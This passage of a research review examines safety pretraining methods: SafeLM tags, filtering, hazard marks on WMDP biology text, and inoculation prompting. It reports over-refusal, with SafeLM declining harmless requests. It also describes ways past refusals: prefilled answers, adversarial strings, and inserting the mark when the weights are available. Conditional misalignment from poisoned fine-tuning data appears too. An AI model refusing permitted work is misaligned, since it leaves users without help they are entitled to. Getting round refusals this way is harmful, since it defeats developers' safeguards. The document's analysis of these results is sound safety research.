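In the chart, filtering and the new data account for 15.8 points of the improvement, and tags with SafeBeam account for at most 14.7. Some of that 14.7 may come from beam search itself, since the comparison has no beam search that ignores the tag. The order in which the researchers added the data may also affect each part's apparent share.

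Filtering alone made the model more compliant. The researchers think a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. General ability hardly changed. The model averaged 42.7% on nine benchmarks, compared with 42.8% without filtering. If the test sample is representative, the filter removed more than a third of the texts, and most of those it removed were harmless. In that case, the false positives did little damage that those benchmarks could detect.

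Among tagging rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, 5% gave the lowest rate of compliance with harmful requests. The researchers also compared tags in pretraining with tags added only during instruction training. After the training on mathematics, the model with early tags complied with about 8% of harmful requests, and the model with late tags complied with about 30%. This gap probably overstates the advantage of early tagging, because the 8% matches the result for the full SafeLM recipe, while the model with late tags had ordinary pretraining without the rewritten texts and refusals. Even so, early tags with SafeBeam lowered the rate more (from 23% to about 8%) than late tags did (from 39% to 30%).

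### Refusing harmless requests

In the researchers' own test for needless refusals, safety pretraining made the model slightly more helpful than ordinary pretraining did. But the published comparison doesn't include SafeBeam, the decoding method through which false positives in the tags would do most of their harm.

Li, Tang and colleagues found more needless refusals when they tested SafeLM themselves. It gave helpful responses to 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for a model they trained without special pretraining data. SafeLM refused to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, calling the style culturally inappropriate. It also refused to write an advertisement for diapers because the product was for children. It scored 13% on a test of following exact instructions, compared with 27% for the other model.

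The tag may not have caused these refusals. The name of the published checkpoint of locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education, but not tags. If this was the version tested, the synthetic refusals are a more likely cause. Classifier errors could contribute there too, because the Llama model has to turn any harmless text scored 4 or 5 into a request that deserves refusal. In the combined classifier's results, 71 texts with a reference score of 0 received a 4 or 5, about a quarter of all the texts it scored 4 or 5. The figure of 71 is uncertain, because the two classifiers' separate results allow at most 29 such errors.

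### Starting after part of pretraining

How long the model trains on tags also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the SafeLM data but introduced the tags, rewritten texts and refusals either at the start of training, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Until these interventions began, each model trained only on text scored as safe.

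With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of training produced the safest models in the main tests. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of training usually produced safer models, and after training on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction training, consistent with the earlier filtering result.

The results differed for attacks that search for a string of odd characters to break a model's refusals. With SafeBeam, the models that started after 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the model that started at the beginning. The best starting point therefore depends on both the decoding method and the attack.

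Sam and colleagues suggest that a longer period of tagged training helps the model link the tag to harmful text more reliably. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers using the models' internal activity could separate safe from unsafe text most easily when tagging started at the beginning of training. But GPT-4o-mini supplied both the labels for this test and the reference labels for SafeLM's classifiers, so the test isn't independent of the tags.

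Early tagging also led to slightly more needless refusals with SafeBeam, although a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful. The test used ordinary requests, and few of them probably fall near the boundary where most false positives occur.

Starting early didn't reduce general ability. The model that started at the beginning averaged 37.2% on the benchmarks, and the one trained only on safe text averaged 36.1%. On trivia questions, they scored 12.7% and 6.0%, which could mean that the rewritten texts preserve facts that a filter deletes. However, Maini and colleagues' filtered model had lost almost nothing on the same trivia benchmark.

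The experiment doesn't isolate timing completely, because a model that starts seeing tags and refusals later also sees fewer of them. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

### Harmful answers learned from harmless text

Even a filter with no errors may not be enough to control a model's behavior. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this in MedSafetyWorld, an invented world of 10,000 drugs and 1,500 health outcomes. Because they wrote the rules that link drugs to outcomes, they know exactly which sentences are harmful.

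"Drug B leads to heart failure" is allowed because a patient may need to know about side effects, but "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" counts as harmful because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure. Both directions are allowed for safe outcomes. The filter deletes every harmful sentence and nothing else. The researchers then trained a model with 135 million parameters on the remaining text and taught it to refuse harmful questions.

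The model refused when asked directly. But when the researchers started its answer with a single word or marker, it named a correct drug for up to 30.6% of the harmful questions. After further training on harmless examples, it did so for 43.2%. It had learned the facts from sentences about side effects, and learned to reverse such facts from sentences about safe outcomes. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings instead of deleting them raised the two rates to 43.0% and 62.0%.

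A broader filter that removed every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Much of this drop was unavoidable, because one of the three types of permitted question asks about harmful side effects, which the filter had deleted. If the three types count equally, getting every question of that type wrong would lower accuracy by about 24 points, which is more than the observed drop. So the experiment doesn't show that the broader filter did much damage to other knowledge.

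The first filter caught every sentence that answers a harmful question, but it missed every sentence about side effects from which a model could work out the answer. Whether those misses count as errors depends on the filter's goal. The invented facts are also unusually easy to infer from their side effects, and a real procedure with many steps would be harder to reconstruct from harmless descriptions.

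*From Data to Behavior* (2026) offers weaker evidence from real text. Fine-tuning a model with 14 billion parameters on harmless instructions that never mention safety raised its rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%. The extra training may have weakened the model's refusals without teaching it anything harmful.

Li, Tang and colleagues propose a different use of tags, called Safety Reflection Pretraining. It adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage of up to about 100 words, and ends the text after an unsafe verdict. Since every passage has a verdict, a long stretch without a warning no longer suggests that the text is safe. In MedSafetyWorld, the method reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on permitted questions was 75%.

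The researchers also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. When given the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, the model with verdicts produced a harmful continuation 7.5% of the time, compared with 64.2% for an ordinary model and 60.9% for SafeLM. Adding verdicts only in pretraining didn't help (65.5%), and adding them only in later training gave 17.7%. The model apparently has to be trained on conversations that contain verdicts before it will use them there.

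This model is also a detector trained on another classifier's labels. That classifier recognized 91.3% of harmful answers on a set of benchmarks, and the trained model recognized 91.2%. The similar rates are what one would expect if the model had learned the classifier's systematic errors along with its correct judgments, but they don't prove that both miss the same answers.

The protection also depends on the developer's control over further training and decoding. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model complied with 7% of harmful requests when the developer had that control and 79.5% when the developer did not, as when anyone can download and modify the weights.

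## Moving the boundary of a hazard mark in biology text

The SafeLM researchers used one fixed set of harm scores, so their results don't show what would happen if more or less text carried the tag. Lee and colleagues tested this with biology text. They marked each sentence that scored above a hazard threshold by placing a special token directly before it, and repeated the training with different thresholds. A quarter of the sentences carried the mark at the highest threshold and 86% at the lowest.

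The researchers started with finished chat models. They first continued pretraining, in which the models learned to predict more raw text that contained the marks. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse hazardous questions unless the mark was present.

### A scale from the clinic to the laboratory

The text consists of 5,000 documents from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers, plus 10,000 Wikipedia passages that help the model keep its general knowledge. Lee and colleagues score each sentence separately because a hazardous paper has many ordinary sentences, such as one reporting how many patients recovered.

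The score starts from two word lists. One has terms for manipulating organisms in a laboratory, such as "plasmid" and "CRISPR". The other has clinical terms, such as "patient", "mortality" and "questionnaire". The researchers took 1,000 sentences that matched only the first list and 1,000 that matched only the second. A small language model turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Subtracting the average clinical embedding from the average laboratory embedding gives a direction, and any sentence can then get a score:

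hazard score = cosine of the angle between the sentence's embedding and that direction

The score can range from −1 to 1. At the main threshold setting of 0.15, 40.5% of the sentences in the biology papers get the mark.

One of the marked documents is about immune disorders and the Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever. Seven of its 18 sentences are marked. One marked sentence lists the immune cells that control infected cells. The sentences before and after it discuss whether defects in immune cells make the infection worse, and they are unmarked. Most readers would call all three harmless. The score measures how much a sentence reads like laboratory biology, which is only loosely related to danger. If the target is text that would help someone cause harm, the marked sentence is a false positive. Dangerous information written in clinical language would probably score low and go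 unmarked.

Lee and colleagues exclude the marks from the loss during continued pretraining, so the model learns to predict the text but not the marks. Unlike the SafeLM models, which learned to predict where a tag belongs, it learns only what kind of text follows a mark.

### Answers with the mark, refusals without it

For fine-tuning, a language model wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on the hazardous papers, all with a hazard score of at least 0.15. Each question is followed by the mark and then the letter of the answer. The training data also includes 500 of these questions without the mark, each followed by a refusal. The researchers mixed in 7,089 examples of ordinary chat and general questions. The mark is absent when the fine-tuned model is in use, so the model should refuse hazardous questions and answer the rest.

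The main tests used Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. After training with marks, its accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Its general score, an average over MMLU questions on biology, virology and subjects outside science, fell only from 79.7 to 74.2. Training on refusals without the marked answers reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9%, but it also cut the general score to 47.9. That model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions in MMLU, compared with 33 for the model trained with marks.

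The advantage also appeared when the models wrote their own answers. The model trained with marks refused 88% of hazardous questions and 30% of virology questions, while the refusal-only model refused 95% and 48%. Three other language models checked the answers to the hazardous questions for practical details that could help someone make a biological agent more dangerous. At least one found such details in 45% of the original model's answers and 7% of those from the model trained with marks.

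The method worked less well on Llama 3.1-8B. Hazardous accuracy fell from 71.8% to 30.2%, and the general score dropped from 71.9 to 56.2.

### More marks and fewer marks

To compare thresholds, Lee and colleagues combine safety and utility in one number. Safety is the share of the original model's hazardous accuracy that has gone, and utility is the share of its virology accuracy that remains. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. For the main model,

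safety = 1 − 17.9/79.2 = 0.77

utility = 48.2/53.6 = 0.90

score = 2 × 0.77 × 0.90 / (0.77 + 0.90) = 0.83

A model that refused everything would score zero, and so would the original model. The next table separates the effect of the marks in continued pretraining from their effect in fine-tuning.

| | **Hazardous biology** | **Virology** | **Combined score** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 79.2% | 53.6% | 0 |
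| **Marks only in fine-tuning** | 36.9% | 50.4% | 0.68 |
| **Marks in both stages** | 17.9% | 48.2% | 0.83 |

Lee and colleagues varied the threshold for marking sentences. With no marks in continued pretraining, the combined score was 0.701, slightly higher than in the table for the same condition. The score peaked at 0.831 with 40.5% of sentences marked. It was lower at 25% because the model answered more hazardous questions correctly, and lower at 86% because virology accuracy fell.

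When the threshold is high, the classifier misses some hazardous sentences. The model doesn't associate those sentences with the mark, so it doesn't refuse all hazardous questions. When the threshold is low, the classifier wrongly marks ordinary virology, and the model also refuses harmless questions.

But moving a threshold doesn't produce random errors. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.25 removes the mark from about 15% of the sentences, the lowest-scoring of those that had one. Random misses would also leave some of the highest-scoring sentences unmarked, which might do more damage. Lowering the threshold adds marks to the sentences that most resemble the hazardous ones, and many of these newly marked sentences probably share vocabulary with the virology test. The same number of false alarms spread evenly over the corpus might harm virology performance less. Without independent labels for the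 sentences, nobody can tell how many misses or false alarms each threshold produced.

The experiment does avoid one weakness of the toxicity studies, because it used the hazard score to place the marks but not to evaluate the model. If the score missed a subject that WMDP-Bio covers, the model's results on that benchmark could reveal the omission.

### A threshold that matches the questions

When the models wrote their own answers, the combined score peaked at a lower threshold, 0.05, with about 64.5% of the sentences marked.

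Lee and colleagues relate this difference to the fine-tuning questions. All the multiple-choice questions scored at least 0.15 for hazard, and the best threshold for them was also 0.15. For the open-ended format, the researchers removed the exam-style wording, and 99.9% of the resulting questions scored at least 0.05. In both cases, marking worked best when it covered text that scored about as high for hazard as the questions that taught the model to refuse. A developer with different questions might therefore need a different threshold, even with the same corpus and the same idea of what is dangerous. The researchers tested only a few thresholds, so the exact best values are uncertain.

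The threshold also mattered less in the open-ended format, probably because a whole sentence of biology follows the mark in fine-tuning and shows the model what kind of text the mark goes with. In the multiple-choice format, only a letter follows the mark, so the model has to learn this mostly from continued pretraining.

Measurements inside the model support this explanation. Lee and colleagues took the activity in one of the last layers and estimated which words it favored. In the model trained with marks in both stages, adding the mark made "Sorry" and "Cannot" less likely and "virus" more likely. In the model trained with marks only in fine-tuning, adding the mark still made "Cannot" less likely but had almost no effect on "virus". This model had learned that the mark turns refusals off but hadn't linked it to biology.

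The benefit of marks in continued pretraining may depend on model size. In a comparison of three sizes of Qwen2.5, the marks raised the combined score from 0.68 to 0.83 at 14 billion parameters but only from 0.55 to 0.56 at 1.5 billion. However, the main results list a score of 0.73 for the smallest model with marks in both stages, so the small gain is hard to interpret.

### Wrong answers after a correct mark

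In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the marks on all 2,000 fine-tuning questions and varied the share of correct answers after the mark from 30% to 100%. The equivalent in a pretraining corpus would be a page that the classifier flags correctly but that contains factual errors.

They wanted to know whether a model must know the hazardous answers to refuse the right questions. They measured this with

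selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

Selectivity is 0.75 for a model that refuses 80% of hazardous questions and 20% of harmless ones, and zero for a model that refuses both kinds equally often.

Models trained on more correct answers did better on hazardous questions when the mark was present, and models that did better on those questions also refused more selectively without the mark. The rank correlation between this accuracy and selectivity was 0.54 over 24 training runs and 0.68 over 15 further runs with answers of several sentences. These correlations are not purely causal evidence, because the researchers controlled the share of correct answers, not the resulting accuracy. In the runs with longer answers, the correlation between selectivity and the share of correct answers was 0.52.

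Lee and colleagues conclude that the model bases its refusal on the answer it would otherwise give, so it must have learned that answer. This fits with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtered models could learn to refuse questions about medicine as a whole but were poor at distinguishing its branches. The experiment gives no information about missing or misplaced marks.

### Marks added to a finished model

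Qwen2.5-14B could answer 79% of the hazardous questions before Lee and colleagues added any marks. It had learned nearly all of this from unmarked text, as if a tagging classifier had missed every hazardous document in the original pretraining. Continued pretraining and fine-tuning could still make it refuse most hazardous questions. Because the marks were added only after the original pretraining, the experiment doesn't show how many misses would be too many if the text had been marked from the start. Lee and colleagues leave that test to future work.

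The keyword lists are another weak point. When the researchers applied the method to cybersecurity, their list of terms for practical attacks included processor instructions such as "call", "push" and "test", which are also everyday English words. They also added about 3,000 harmless security questions to the fine-tuning data, because the model otherwise tended to refuse them.

The method is meant for models that people can reach only through a company's servers, where only the company can put the mark at the start of an answer. A user gains nothing by typing the mark into a question, and the refusal rate on hazardous questions rises slightly, from 86% to 89%. But anyone who has the weights can put the mark where the company would, and accuracy on WMDP-Bio then returns to 80.4%, slightly above the original model's. Extra training against attempts to get around the refusals didn't prevent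 this. In the open-ended format, this training reduced accuracy on hazardous questions to 1.3% without the mark, but accuracy with the mark was still 43.6%, about the same as the original model's.

### Marking only some of the examples

Lee and colleagues' method is based on inoculation prompting, in which the training data includes an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that inoculation prompting also works when only some of the training examples include the instruction. They fine-tuned a model on a set of answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French, and put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish ones. Without the instruction, the model then answered in French.

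In practice, a classifier has to decide which examples get the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, the fine-tuning study in which misses did more damage than false alarms, also shows how few misses are enough to do damage. The main setup had 5,000 training examples. Three quarters showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait and carried the instruction. The other 1,250 were clean examples, which showed only the wanted trait and had various other prompts. Only 250 of these were distinct, and each was repeated about five times. To imitate misses, the researchers replaced some of the clean answers with versions that had the unwanted trait. The last column gives the average strength of that trait, from 0 to 100, under prompts that didn't ask for it.

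| **Examples without the instruction that show the trait** | **Examples with the trait that lack the instruction** | **Strength of the trait** |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 22 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 30 |
| 25% | 7.6% | 44 |
| 50% | 14% | 59 |

In the second row, recall is still above 98%, and the misses are only about a dozen distinct answers, each repeated about five times. When half of the answers with the instruction were made clean instead, the strength fell slightly, to 20. With the instruction present, the trait weakened roughly in proportion to the number of clean answers, as the mixture formula from the image experiments predicts.

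The researchers therefore recommend adding the instruction to every example unless the classifier is confident that the unwanted trait is absent. *Inoculate Everything*, a proposal without experiments, also suggests describing the uncertainty to the model. However, Prabhumoye and colleagues had found that exact toxicity scores worked less well than two fixed values.

This advice may not suit a hazard mark, because most of the text it marks by mistake is the biology closest to the hazardous text. The fine-tuning study also had many clean examples without the instruction, from which the model could learn how to behave. Marking every uncertain sentence would probably make Lee and colleagues' model refuse more virology questions.

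### Patterns that nobody chose as a mark

A mark can also suppress behavior that the developer wants to keep. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can have this effect. If the same words appear with every training example, the model may show what it learned only when those words are present. Varying the wording helped restore the wanted behavior but often brought back some of the unwanted behavior too.

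Some of the benefit of a hazard mark could therefore come from having any fixed token in the fine-tuning data. As a control, Lee and colleagues point to their model that saw marks only in fine-tuning, since the mark had no meaning before that stage. That model showed about two thirds of the drop in accuracy on hazardous material, though its refusal training must have contributed. The remaining third came from the marks in continued pretraining.

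Teaching a model a token's meaning beforehand doesn't guarantee that bad behavior will stay within the context the token marks. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a context named by a new token. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice given in that context. Outside the context, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a similar model that hadn't seen the documents. But prompts resembling the fine-tuning prompts brought back some of the bad behavior even without the token. An ordinary inoculation prompt suppressed the risky advice better, and the results didn't carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

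A topic can act as a mark too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A filter that caught every poisonous recipe except those with fish would leave a training set much like this one, and a test with ordinary questions would not reveal the problem.
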